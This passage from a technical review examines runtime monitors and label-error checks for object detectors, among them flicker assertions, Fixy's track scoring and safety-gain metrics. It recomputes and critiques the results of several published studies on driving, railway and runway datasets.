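Two further gaps make it hard to judge what the label prior added. Chen and colleagues sort the alarms by type but do not report how many errors set off both checks. Some of the 46 correct location and size alarms may have been for boxes that also changed class or disappeared a frame later, which the comparison of frames would have caught anyway. The paper also has no baseline, such as a higher confidence threshold. If most of the flagged boxes had low confidence scores, raising the threshold slightly would have removed them without any dictionary.

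The number of frames is also missing, so we cannot calculate how often a driver or a planner would face a false alarm. If, for example, the five scenarios had 2,000 frames in total at ten frames a second, they lasted 200 seconds. The monitor would then have raised a false alarm about every two seconds and more than three correct alarms every second. A car cannot brake for every alarm, so how useful the alarms are depends on how the rest of the system responds to them.

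### Running time

Chen and colleagues wrote the monitor in Python and ran it on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-7700 processor. The table shows how many milliseconds the monitor added per frame.

| Scenario | Average | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 25 | 155 |
| 2 | 72 | 8 | 148 |
| 3 | 58 | 1 | 126 |
| 4 | 39 | 12 | 76 |
| 5 | 47 | 12 | 130 |

They describe the speed as around 20 frames a second, which is also their minimum for use in a car. That allows 50 milliseconds per frame, and only two of the five scenarios averaged within that limit. The mean of the five averages is 56 milliseconds, or about 18 frames a second. Cheng and colleagues use ten frames a second as a realistic rate for a driving system. All five averages fit within the resulting limit of 100 milliseconds, but the slowest frame exceeded it in every scenario except the fourth. The slowest frame overall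 took 155 milliseconds, in which a car at 45 miles per hour covers about three metres.

The tracker does nearly all the computation. It describes the image patch around an object by the directions of its edges (a histogram of gradients), then uses a correlation filter to search the next frame for the best match. The dictionary lookup needs no image processing.

Chen and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is a simpler tracker, which would be faster but might link the wrong objects more often. The other is a time limit, after which the monitor reports a time-out and moves on to the next frame. If the tracker follows each object separately, as trackers of this kind usually do, the time-outs would occur mostly in heavy traffic, where a missed error may matter most.

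### Later tests and newer detectors

The main follow-up is *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which develops both checks further under new names and tests them on public datasets with open-source detectors. According to the abstract, which gives no figures and does not name the detectors, the framework identified most of the abnormalities. Rongjie Yan and Chih-Hong Cheng also worked on the 2021 paper, so this is not an independent replication, and none by another group has turned up. The article links to a public repository, which should make replication easier.

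An independent test would be useful, because monitors often do worse in later tests than in the papers that introduced them. Ferreira and colleagues report that an earlier comparison by some of them found unsatisfactory results for several methods that had done well in their original papers. They conclude that current research does not firmly establish how well any of the techniques work. A single set of results from Chen and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that their monitor works, although the earlier comparison is not evidence against that monitor in particular.

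The 2021 precision also may not apply to a newer detector. Many false alarms have little to do with the detector's quality, since hidden objects disappear from a good detector's output too. If a newer detector made half as many errors on the same videos and the false alarms stayed at 101, precision would fall from 87 to 77 per cent. With a tenth as many errors, it would fall to about 40 per cent. In practice, a steadier detector would probably cause fewer tracking mistakes, and so somewhat fewer false alarms.

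## Audits of recorded video and human labels

Chen and colleagues reviewed alarms by hand to evaluate their monitor. Other groups routinely run a check over recorded data, have people verify what it flags, and use the confirmed errors to correct labels or retrain the detector. Such an audit can use later frames as well as earlier ones, and a false alarm only takes up some of a reviewer's time.

### The flicker rule

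*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes model assertions, which are short programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and return a severity score, or zero if they find nothing wrong. The flicker assertion checks for objects that blink in and out of a video, as real cars do not. It gives each new object an identity number and keeps that number for as long as the object persists. The engineer chooses a time $T$, and the assertion allows an object to appear or disappear only once within any window of $T$ seconds. A car that drives into view therefore passes, but one that the detector finds, misses and finds again within $T$ seconds raises an alarm.

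Three other assertions cover related mistakes. "Appear" flags objects that the detector reports only briefly, "multibox" flags three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily, and "agree" flags disagreements between a camera and a lidar. Each assertion takes fewer than 25 lines of code, or at most 60 with its helper functions.

Kang and colleagues ran the first three assertions on night-time video from a street camera and the fourth on driving data. They then checked 50 random alarms from each by hand.

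| Assertion | Error in the detector or the identity numbers | Error in the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | 100% | 96% |
| Appear | 100% | 88% |
| Multibox | not applicable | 100% |
| Agree | not applicable | 98% |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for monitoring the detector. Two of the 50 flicker alarms were false because the detector was right and the program had confused the identity numbers. With only 50 alarms, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the flicker rule's precision is about 87 to 99 per cent.

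The assertions also found errors that a higher confidence threshold would not have removed. Some of the wrong boxes had higher scores than about 94 per cent of all boxes. A missed object has no score, so for the flicker rule Kang and colleagues used the average score of the surrounding boxes. The KITTI alarm review has no such comparison with confidence.

The precision of such rules depends on what the camera films. In *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection*, Jin, RoyChowdhury and colleagues (2018) looked for detections that scored at least 0.8 but had no match in the neighbouring frames. They searched those frames for the same image patch and counted a detection as isolated if no box there overlapped the patch by at least 0.2. Of the 511 isolated face detections they checked, 453 were false, 42 were ambiguous and 16 were real faces. Of the 328 isolated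 pedestrian detections, 244 were false, 21 were ambiguous and 63 (about one in five) were real pedestrians. The pedestrian videos came from cars and from people walking, so many of those pedestrians may have been visible only briefly.

Jin and colleagues also searched for gaps, where the detector loses an object for a single frame. In a sample of 300 frames, about 94 per cent of the gaps for faces and 83 per cent of those for pedestrians were real misses. They point out that these findings do not mean that most false detections are isolated.

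### Retraining on flagged frames

If a car is present before and after a gap in detections, a program can estimate the missing box and use it as a training label. In 2020, Kang and colleagues retrained their detector on 750 frames that had triggered the flicker rule and 250 random ones, with no new human labels. The detector's mean average precision on video from another day rose from 34.4 to 49.9 per cent.

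This gain is hard to attribute to the flicker rule alone. The original detector had learned from still photographs, so any training on this camera's video might have helped, and the experiment did not test training on 1,000 ordinary frames for comparison. Jin and colleagues did run such controls for pedestrian detection. The table shows the average miss rate, where lower is better.

| Training | Miss rate |
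|---|---|
| Original detector | 23.8% |
| Original detector, trained for longer | 22.4% |
| Isolated detections treated as errors | 18.8% |
| Gaps filled in | 19.4% |
| Both | 18.7% |

They also trained a detector on the same video frames but treated the isolated detections as real pedestrians. This helped only a little, so most of the improvement came from correcting the errors. With a stronger detector, however, treating the isolated detections as errors reduced false detections but made the detector miss more pedestrians, possibly because some of the "errors" were real pedestrians that it learned to ignore. Filling the gaps alone gave a miss rate of 8.7 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent for filling the gaps and correcting the isolated detections together.

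Engineers can instead send flagged frames to human labellers. When Kang and colleagues chose frames this way, their detector reached an average precision of 62 per cent with 40 per cent fewer labels than when they chose frames at random or by low confidence.

### Broken tracks and stereo disagreement

Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, built a system that searches only for missed objects. It generates candidates in two ways:

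- A tracker follows each detected car into the next frame. If no detection there overlaps the tracked box by at least 50 per cent, the tracked box becomes a candidate.
- The system takes each detection from the right-hand camera of a stereo pair and shifts it to where the object should be in the left-hand image. If no detection matches it there, the shifted box becomes a candidate.

Many candidates are not misses, because trackers drift and a car visible in one view may be hidden in the other. A second model, a random forest, therefore classifies each candidate as a miss or a false alarm using 11 measurements, plus track length for broken tracks. The most useful measurements were the overlap with other candidate boxes and, for tracks, the confidence of those boxes, followed by the candidate's position and size. The random forest thus learns something like a label prior, but for missed cars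 instead of detected ones.

The researchers trained the detectors, tracker and random forest on images from a video game and tested them on KITTI. The table gives average precision for judging the candidates.

| Detector | Tracks: flag all | Tracks: random forest | Stereo: flag all | Stereo: random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
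| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

If a system flags every candidate, its average precision is the share of candidates that are real misses. For RRC, the best of the three detectors, 87 per cent of the broken tracks corresponded to a missed car, so the random forest could add little to that precision.

The 0.94 measures how well the random forest separates good candidates from bad ones, not the share of missed cars that the system found. A car that the detector never finds produces no candidate. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also give an example in which a car pulls out of a driveway and the detector finds it ten frames late, when a collision may already have happened.

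The two cues find largely different errors. For RRC on KITTI, broken tracks gave 1,335 predicted errors and stereo gave 1,509, with only 493 in common. If the cues were independent and every prediction correct, the total number of missed cars would be roughly

$\dfrac{1335 \times 1509}{493} \approx 4{,}090$

and the two cues together would have found 2,351 of them, or 58 per cent. Biologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping in the same way. The true share found is probably lower, because cars that the detector never finds are invisible to both cues and some of the predictions are false.

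A fleet operator can also plot the errors on a map to show engineers where to test more. In recordings from Oxford, some junctions had about twice the error rate of others that looked similar.

### How Fixy scores a track

In 2020, Kang and colleagues bought labels for 1,000 random frames of their street video from Scale AI, a labelling company. Of the 469 boxes, 32 had the wrong class. A hand-written rule that an object must keep the same class across frames caught only four of these errors. Few vehicles may have appeared in more than one of the random frames, in which case there was often nothing to compare.

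*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) introduces Fixy, which learns what is normal from existing labels. The user supplies features, such as the volume of a box or the speed of an object, and Fixy learns how often each value occurs, by default with a kernel density estimate.

Fixy works on three-dimensional boxes from human labellers and from a lidar detector. It groups overlapping boxes in the same frame into a bundle, and links bundles from successive frames into a track. Volume and speed have a separate distribution for each class. Three further features are set by hand: one favours objects close to the car, one selects bundles that only the detector reported, and one discards tracks with two boxes or fewer.

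A factor graph records which boxes each feature depends on. It has one node for every box and one for every feature value, with a line between them if the feature uses that box. A volume is connected to one box and a speed to two. For a track with boxes $x_1$ and $x_2$, the graph represents the product

$g(x_1, x_2) = f_{\text{vol}}(x_1)\, f_{\text{vol}}(x_2)\, f_{\text{speed}}(x_1, x_2)$

Multiplying the factors treats the features as independent, which Kang and colleagues list as an assumption. Fixy then takes logarithms and averages them over the $m$ feature values:

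$\text{score} = \dfrac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln f_i$

Without the division by $m$, a truck tracked for 100 frames would usually score far lower than the same truck tracked for 10. The paper calls the score a negative log-likelihood, but its formula and worked example have no minus sign, so a higher score means a more plausible track.

In that example, the labellers missed a truck that the lidar detector found in two frames. Its volumes are 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and its speed is 2 metres per second. If the learned distributions give these the values 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, then

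$\text{score} = \dfrac{\ln 0.37 + \ln 0.39 + \ln 0.21}{3} \approx \dfrac{-0.99 - 0.94 - 1.56}{3} \approx -1.17$

The number has no meaning by itself. Fixy uses it only to rank the truck against other tracks.

### Missed objects and invented ones

Fixy uses the same score to find both objects that labellers missed and false detections. For missed objects, it drops every track that contains a human label and ranks the rest from most to least plausible, because an unlabelled track with a normal size and speed is probably a real object. For false detections, it replaces each value $f$ with $1 - f$, so that implausible tracks come first.

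This replacement does not exactly reverse the order. The table compares the truck with two made-up tracks, one with normal volumes but a single impossible jump in position, and one that is slightly odd throughout.

| Track | Values | Score with $f$ | Score with $1-f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.37, 0.39, 0.21 | −1.17 | −0.40 |
| Impossible jump | 0.40, 0.40, 0.001 | −2.91 | −0.34 |
| Slightly odd | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | −2.30 | −0.11 |

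With $f$, the jump makes its track the least plausible of the three. With $1-f$, the slightly odd track ranks as the most suspicious, because $1 - 0.001$ is almost the same as $1 - 0.1$ and the two normal volumes pull the average down. Sorting the original scores from lowest to highest would avoid this. It would also avoid taking the logarithm of a negative number, since a density can be greater than 1 when a feature varies little, which makes $1-f$ negative.

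### How well Fixy finds errors

Kang and colleagues tested Fixy on 46 scenes from a public driving dataset by Lyft and 13 scenes of their own. Commercial companies had labelled and checked both datasets. The researchers looked for objects that the labellers had missed by reviewing the ten highest-ranked candidates, and compared Fixy with one of the 2020 assertions. That assertion does not rank its alarms usefully, so they sorted the alarms either at random or by the detector's confidence. The table shows what share of the top ten were real label errors.

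| Method | Lyft | Internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Fixy | 69% | 76% |
| Assertion, random order | 32% | 49% |
| Assertion, ordered by confidence | 39% | 71% |

The paper's claim of "up to 2× higher precision" holds for Lyft when the assertion's alarms are in random order. When they are sorted by confidence, the ratio is 1.8 on Lyft and only 1.07 on the internal data. The researchers had trained the internal detector on labels that auditors had already corrected, and they say this made its predictions better calibrated. The learned sizes and speeds thus seem to add less when the detector is better.

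The Lyft figures cover only the 32 scenes in which the researchers found errors. If Fixy had also listed ten false candidates in each of the other 14 scenes, its precision would have been about 48 per cent. The internal figures come from a single scene, which had failed an audit.

The recall of 75 per cent is based on equally little data. The researchers searched one 15-second internal scene exhaustively and found 24 unlabelled objects. Fixy had ranked 18 of them in the top ten for their class. With four classes, a reviewer would have had to check up to 40 candidates to find those 18. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the recall is about 55 to 88 per cent.

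Fixy flagged a motorcycle that both the labellers and the first internal audit had missed. It was close to the car but visible for less than a second between other vehicles.

To look for detector errors, the researchers first removed everything that three hand-written assertions had already found. Over five Lyft scenes, 82 per cent of Fixy's top ten were real errors, compared with 42 per cent for detections near a confidence threshold. Some of the wrong detections had confidence scores as high as 95 per cent. Their boxes had unlikely sizes or speeds, but the assertions missed them because the boxes overlapped from frame to frame and so did not flicker.

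Confidence has since proved hard to beat at finding errors in human labels. Penquitt and colleagues used their new annotations to test several published methods, though not Fixy. The simplest method takes the detections that match no label and ranks them by confidence. On KITTI its precision was 57 per cent and its recall 62 per cent, compared with 41 and 34 per cent for ObjectLab, the best of the specialised methods there. Earlier studies had tested such methods mostly on artificial label errors, where they did well. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) also reports that up to 66 per cent of the errors in KITTI's pedestrian labels went undetected.

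### When the prior learns from wrong labels

Fixy learns what is normal from labels that contain the errors it is meant to find. Whether this matters depends on how the errors are distributed.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 car labels are wrong. The correct labels have volumes around 14 cubic metres, with a standard deviation of 3, and the wrong ones are scattered evenly between 0 and 100 cubic metres. The wrong labels add a density of only 0.0001 at any volume, about 1/1,300 of the density at a typical car's volume. A wrong label of 60 cubic metres therefore still looks very implausible, whereas in a dictionary it would widen the interval.

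Suppose the 100 wrong labels are all vans of about 25 cubic metres that one annotator labelled as cars. If their volumes have a standard deviation of 1 cubic metre, they raise the density at 25 cubic metres to about 0.004. A mislabelled van then looks twice as plausible as a real car of 23 cubic metres, so Fixy would rank the car's correct label as more suspicious than the van's wrong one.

Missing labels work differently, because an object without a label contributes nothing to the distribution. Let $p(x)$ be the true distribution of a feature and $a(x)$ the probability that a labeller draws a box around an object with that value. The labels then follow

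$p_{\text{labels}}(x) = \dfrac{p(x)\,a(x)}{\int p(u)\,a(u)\,du}$

If labellers miss objects at random, $a$ is constant and cancels out, so the prior stays correct even if half the labels are missing. If they mostly miss one kind of object, the prior understates how common that kind is. For example, if half of all visible cars are distant and labellers mark 98 per cent of the near cars but only 20 per cent of the distant ones, distant cars make up 17 per cent of the labels instead of 50. If labellers never mark distant cars, every correct detection of one is implausible under the prior.

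Most omissions in real datasets are systematic in this way. Of the 22,710 unlabelled objects that Penquitt and colleagues counted in KITTI, only 961 were clear cases at least 40 pixels tall. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports that reviewers who rechecked 97 KITTI images added 430 boxes. Of these, 425 were cars, mostly distant, partly hidden or cut off by the image border. An image-based label prior would have gaps in the same places.

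Fixy's volume feature is less vulnerable, because a distant car has the same volume as a near one. But Fixy can rank a missed object only if the detector reports it, and a detector trained on incomplete labels may learn to ignore the same objects. Penquitt and colleagues found signs of this. The average precision of YOLOv8, which they had fine-tuned for KITTI, fell from 74.7 per cent on the original labels to 26.7 per cent on the new ones. That of Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 per cent. They think that the fine-tuned detectors had adapted to the original labels, and that some of Grounding DINO's apparent false detections were real objects without labels.

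Systematic errors can also affect speed. A rotating lidar takes about 100 milliseconds for one scan, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres. Labellers fit the box to the lidar points, but the dataset gives every box in the scan the same timestamp. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place, with fast-moving objects the worst affected. A constant delay of 30 milliseconds shifts that car's box by 0.9 metres in every frame, so a speed check can't detect the error. If the delay disappears from one frame to the next, the computed speed is wrong by 9 metres per second. When many labels contain such jumps, the wrong speeds fall within the normal range of the learned distribution.

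Rechecking a clean sample of labels before fitting the prior would reduce all of these problems, but only if the reviewers are more careful than the original labellers. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* warns that poor annotations can introduce more errors than they fix.

### Rules for railway labels

Rules written from general knowledge avoid the circularity, because they are not learned from the labels. *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations* (Freund, Naumann and colleagues, 2026) presents nine such rules for OSDaR23, a public dataset of 45 recordings from trains in Germany. Two resemble a label prior. One flags three-dimensional boxes that are too large or too small for their class, such as a person more than 3 metres tall, and the other flags railway tracks drawn above the horizon. The remaining seven check for missing or contradictory attributes and for mistakes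 such as swapped left and right rails.

People had already checked the dataset by hand, but the rules still flagged 35,931 errors among 1,651,208 labels and attributes, or 2.2 per cent. Freund and colleagues then reviewed all of the flags. Six rules had a precision of 100 per cent and three had 96 or 97 per cent. Among those three, the size rule wrongly flagged a construction vehicle with its excavator arm fully extended, and the horizon rule gave false alarms on slopes because it assumes flat ground.

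The study did not measure recall, and the tool's nine rules can find only nine kinds of error. No rule checks for an unlabelled person beside the track, and the tool could not find one because it reads the label files but not the images.

### From a ranked list to an alarm

A monitor in a moving vehicle has to assess the current frame, so a check's precision in an audit is a poor guide to how well it would work on the road.

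The audits often use information that is not yet available when an alarm is due. The flicker rule confirms a miss only when the object reappears, up to $T$ seconds later. Fixy's search for missed objects compares tracks with human labels and ignores tracks with fewer than three boxes. Its search for invented objects needs no labels, so it is closer to runtime monitoring, but it still scores whole tracks, including frames after the error.

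A ranking also needs no threshold, and setting one is the hardest decision for a runtime monitor. Any scene with enough candidates has a top ten, even if it contains no errors. A runtime monitor has to fix its threshold in advance and raise no alarm when nothing is wrong. The precision of Fixy's top ten does not measure how often Fixy would raise a false alarm at a fixed threshold.

Speed is a smaller obstacle. Fixy processes a 15-second scene in under five seconds on one processor core, or about 33 milliseconds per frame at ten frames a second. This is a batch average, so a single frame could take longer. Ramanagopal and colleagues report 5 milliseconds per frame for their measurements and random forest, excluding the tracking or stereo matching that a vehicle must also run. In 2020, Kang and colleagues wrote that they had not thoroughly evaluated their assertions in real-time systems.

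Checks that need only one box, such as the railway rule on object size, transfer most easily. A vehicle could run that rule on each detection as soon as it appears, if it has three-dimensional boxes. But the high precision on human labels might not carry over, because detected boxes are usually less exact.

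## Measuring whether a monitor makes a system safer

A monitor with accurate alarms may still do little for safety. It may catch harmless errors and miss dangerous ones, or the vehicle's reactions to the alarms may create new hazards. Some researchers therefore measure how the whole system changes when they add a monitor.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Many published evaluations measure how well a monitor finds inputs unlike the training data. Guérin and colleagues tested whether such evaluations also measure how well it finds the network's errors. They took three collections of small images that networks had learned to classify, and paired each with nine sets of unusual images. Some sets showed unknown classes, some were brighter, blurred or pixelated, and some contained adversarial changes, which are designed to mislead a network. They used two networks for each pair, which gave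 54 scenarios.

They first tested a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which they could simulate because they knew the source of every image. When the unusual images showed unknown classes, this detector typically missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, because networks also misclassify ordinary images. With the altered and adversarial images, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

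These shares depend on how many unusual images the test contains. Suppose a classifier gets 630 of 10,000 ordinary images wrong, and the test adds 10,000 images of unknown classes, which it cannot get right. The perfect detector then catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94 per cent. If only 100 images of unknown classes appear in use alongside the same ordinary images, it catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14 per cent.

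Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and the ranking changed with the task. The monitor of Henzinger and colleagues, which encloses neuron values, clearly caught the largest share of errors but was not clearly ahead at finding unusual images.

One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor built from all the training data treats those images as normal. When Guérin and colleagues left out such images, a basic version of that monitor caught 77 per cent of errors on average instead of 75, with the same precision. An engineer could try the same with a label prior by storing only the labels that the detector found, but a correct detection of a kind it used to miss would then raise a false alarm.

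### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for comparing a system with and without its monitor. Let $R^S$ be a score for how safe the events after an input are, and $R^M$ a score for how much of its task the system completes. If $f$ is the detector, $m$ the monitor and $f^*$ a detector that is always right, the averages over $n$ test inputs are

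$SG = \dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R^S_{f,m}(x_i) - R^S_f(x_i)\right)$

$RH = \dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R^S_{f^*}(x_i) - R^S_{f,m}(x_i)\right)$

$AC = \dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R^M_f(x_i) - R^M_{f,m}(x_i)\right)$

Safety gain (SG) is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard (RH) is the hazard that remains, and availability cost (AC) is the lost performance. SG and RH add up to the total hazard of the detector without a monitor. This sum must be the same for every monitor tested with the same detector on the same data, so readers can use it to check published figures.

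The simplest scoring deducts one point of safety for each input where the detector is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm, and one point of availability for each input where the detector is right and the monitor raises an alarm. Safety gain is then the number of caught errors divided by the number of inputs $n$, residual hazard is the number of missed errors divided by $n$, and availability cost is the number of false alarms divided by $n$.

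Dario and colleagues' equations for safety gain divide by the total number of images, dangerous or not. The denominator is easy to get wrong because they describe safety gain in words as the proportion of dangerous images that the monitor filters out, which sounds like recall.

*Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that looks for body parts that belong to no detected person. One of the paper's detectors missed at least one person in 3,885 of 11,691 photographs. The monitor raised an alarm on 1,698 of those 3,885 photographs, and on 495 photographs in which the detector missed no one.

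| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 1,698 / 11,691 | 0.145 |
| Residual hazard | 2,187 / 11,691 | 0.187 |
| Availability cost | 495 / 11,691 | 0.042 |
| Recall | 1,698 / 3,885 | 44% |
| False-alarm rate | 495 / 7,806 | 6% |
| Precision | 1,698 / 2,193 | 77% |

If a better detector missed people in only 389 photographs and the monitor still caught 44 per cent of these, the safety gain would drop to about 0.015 because the monitor would have fewer errors to find. Safety gain therefore measures what a monitor adds to one system, and researchers cannot use it to rank monitors tested with different detectors.

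### Scoring images and scoring objects

The table counts photographs, so it does not show whether the monitor found the right person. For example, a detector might report ten boxes in each of 100 images, with one wrong box per image. A monitor that flags one random box per image would have perfect precision and recall if researchers scored whole images, because every image contains an error and triggers an alarm. If they scored individual boxes, both figures would be about 10 per cent.

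Schwaiger and colleagues scored their monitor both ways. The monitor uses a second detector to find eight kinds of body part, such as heads, hands and lower legs. It flags a possible false detection when a person box contains no body part, and a possible missed person when a body part lies outside every person box. The second check can find people who have no box, which a label prior for single frames cannot do. For comparison, the researchers built a baseline that uses another person detector instead of the body-part detector.

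For false detections, how useful the monitor looks depends on whether it is scored by image or by object. With the same person detector as before, the body-part monitor raised a correct alarm on 304 photographs and a false one on 117, which looks clearly useful. For the object scores, Schwaiger and colleagues assumed that the system deletes every suspected box, and subtracted the real people it would lose from the false detections it would remove. The result was only slightly above zero. The image score does not count the real people whom the monitor would discard from an image that also contains a false detection. The baseline's object score was negative throughout, so it would have deleted more real people than false detections.

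The monitor did much better at finding missed people. The researchers scored this by subtracting the number of false body parts from the number of missed people found. The monitor's score was up to nine times the baseline's on COCO and up to five times on Pascal VOC.

This kind of balance gives the same weight to losing a correct detection of a person and removing a false detection. That favors the monitor, because a vehicle that ignores a real pedestrian is usually more likely to cause harm than one that brakes for a false detection.

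### What the system does after an alarm

The same alarm can prevent or cause an accident, depending on the response. The table shows what happens when a monitor flags a pedestrian box.

| Response | The pedestrian is a ghost | The pedestrian is real |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the box | The vehicle avoids needless braking | The planner loses sight of the person |
| Keep the box and slow down | The vehicle loses time | The vehicle has more time to stop |
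| Hand over to a driver | The driver takes over needlessly | The outcome depends on how fast the driver reacts |

Deleting boxes requires extremely precise alarms. Let $q$ be the share of flagged pedestrians that are ghosts, $C_g$ the harm from keeping a ghost and $C_p$ the harm from losing a real person. Deletion reduces the expected harm only if

$q\,C_g > (1-q)\,C_p$

If nine in ten flagged pedestrians are ghosts (false detections), deleting them all reduces harm only if losing a real person is less than nine times as harmful as keeping a ghost. If it is 1,000 times as harmful, more than 99.9 per cent of the flagged pedestrians must be ghosts. A label prior is a poor basis for deletion because it sometimes flags real people in unusual places.

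Guerin and colleagues tested their monitor, and the car's response to its alarms, in a driving simulator. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car stops if the detector reports a pedestrian in a critical area ahead. The car also stops if the monitor raises an alarm, which happens when image contrast is too low or when boxes in consecutive frames are inconsistent, for example because a box suddenly appears in front of the car. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing image areas.

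| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When hazard was measured by detector errors, the monitor caught about three quarters of it with little downside. But it prevented only about four of eight accidents and reduced the share of time the car spent driving by 80 percentage points.

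The loss of driving time was large because a stop ended the run, so one false alarm eliminated all the remaining frames. If 6.5 per cent of frames raised independent false alarms, the first would come after about 15 of the 220 frames on average. Stopping could also have worse consequences in practice than in the simulation, because the simulated car stopped instantly and the accident score counted only collisions with the pedestrian.

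Whether an alarm makes the system safer depends on how the system responds to it. A check for sudden appearances is meant to catch false detections, but it can also flag a real pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car. Stopping the car would protect the pedestrian even though the alarm is false, while deleting the detection box could cause a collision.

False alarms can also reduce safety when the alternative is worse than the option the monitor rejected. In another experiment, Guerin and colleagues studied a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. One network proposes landing zones, and the monitor examines each again at higher resolution. If it rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute where it is. The monitor identified about 80 per cent of the unsafe zones, but it reduced the hazard at the places where the drone would actually land by only about a third. On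 some images the monitor can make the landing less safe, because it rejects a good zone and leaves the drone with a worse one.

The denominators also need checking. For the unsafe zones, the published safety gain is 0.805 and the residual hazard is 0.195, which add up to 1. Unless every proposed zone was unsafe, these are shares of the unsafe zones only. For the final landing places, the safety gain is 0.108 and the residual hazard is 0.212, which add up to 0.32, so the two pairs are not on the same scale.

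### The runway study

Dario and colleagues used these measures to compare monitors for a detector that finds the runway during a landing. The system is meant to work out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image. They specified four operating conditions:

- The runway has distinctive markings, such as a centreline.
- The aircraft is inside the permitted approach cone of exactly one runway.
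- The whole runway is visible.
- It is clear daylight, without fog, rain or other bad weather.

The cone covers distances from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, descent angles from 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and up to 4 degrees to either side. It also limits the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw.

Dario and colleagues took their images from LARD, a public dataset for runway detection. Only 7,868 of its 12,212 synthetic training images (64 per cent) were inside the cone. A detector trained on all of them would have learned partly from situations in which nobody intended to use it, so they removed the images outside the cone. They trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of five other runways, because pictures of the same runway are too similar to serve as an independent check.

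The three monitors work in series, and an image has to pass all of them.

1. The operating-conditions monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the cone. It does not check the weather, which the dataset does not record.
2. The out-of-distribution monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The researchers fitted a curve to the training values of each property and set limits at a chosen percentile, for example 1 per cent. An image outside any limit raises an alarm.
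3. The out-of-model-scope monitor reads values from the detector's last layer before the output. It compares them with enclosures around the values from correct detections in training.

Dario and colleagues did not test any of the box checks they class as consistency monitors, so their results do not measure how well a label prior works on runways.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each. The detector had a precision of 86.9 per cent and a recall of 78.1 per cent at the strict overlap threshold of 0.7. Dario and colleagues counted an image as wrong if it contained a false detection or a missed runway, and report that 20.2 per cent were wrong. That figure is hard to reconcile with the recall, since missing 21.9 per cent of runways should make at least 21.9 per cent of images wrong. Dario and colleagues do not explain the gap of about 37 images.

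The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the safety gain of a monitor that rejects the same number of images at random.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Out of distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
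| Out of model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| Conditions and distribution | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.070 |
| Conditions and model scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
| Distribution and model scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together the monitors caught about half of the images that the detector got wrong, but they rejected 41 per cent of all images, and the detector had been right on three quarters of the rejected images. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is too low for safety-critical use.

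The comparison with random alarms is even less favourable. The first monitor caught only about ten more wrong images than random rejection would have, and the second about five more. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor did clearly better, with about twice the gain of random rejection. The monitors' gains nearly add up, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement one another, but the gains of independent random monitors would nearly add up too. However, the operating-conditions monitor works as intended when it rejects a landing from outside the cone, even if the detector happens to find the runway.

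The out-of-distribution monitor also rejected more test images than expected, at 19 per cent. Its limits exclude the lowest and highest 1 per cent of values for each of four properties, so it should reject at most about 8 per cent of images like those in training. The new runways may look different from those in training, or the fitted curves may describe the extreme values poorly.

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted every test image in five ways at three levels of severity. The table gives their results for the lowest and highest levels, written as safety gain / availability cost.

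| Corruption | Wrong images | Out of distribution | Out of model scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, low | 0.281 | 0.238 / 0.572 | 0.066 / 0.085 |
| Brightness, high | 0.605 | 0.605 / 0.395 | 0.204 / 0.098 |
| Defocus blur, low | 0.246 | 0.073 / 0.267 | 0.055 / 0.082 |
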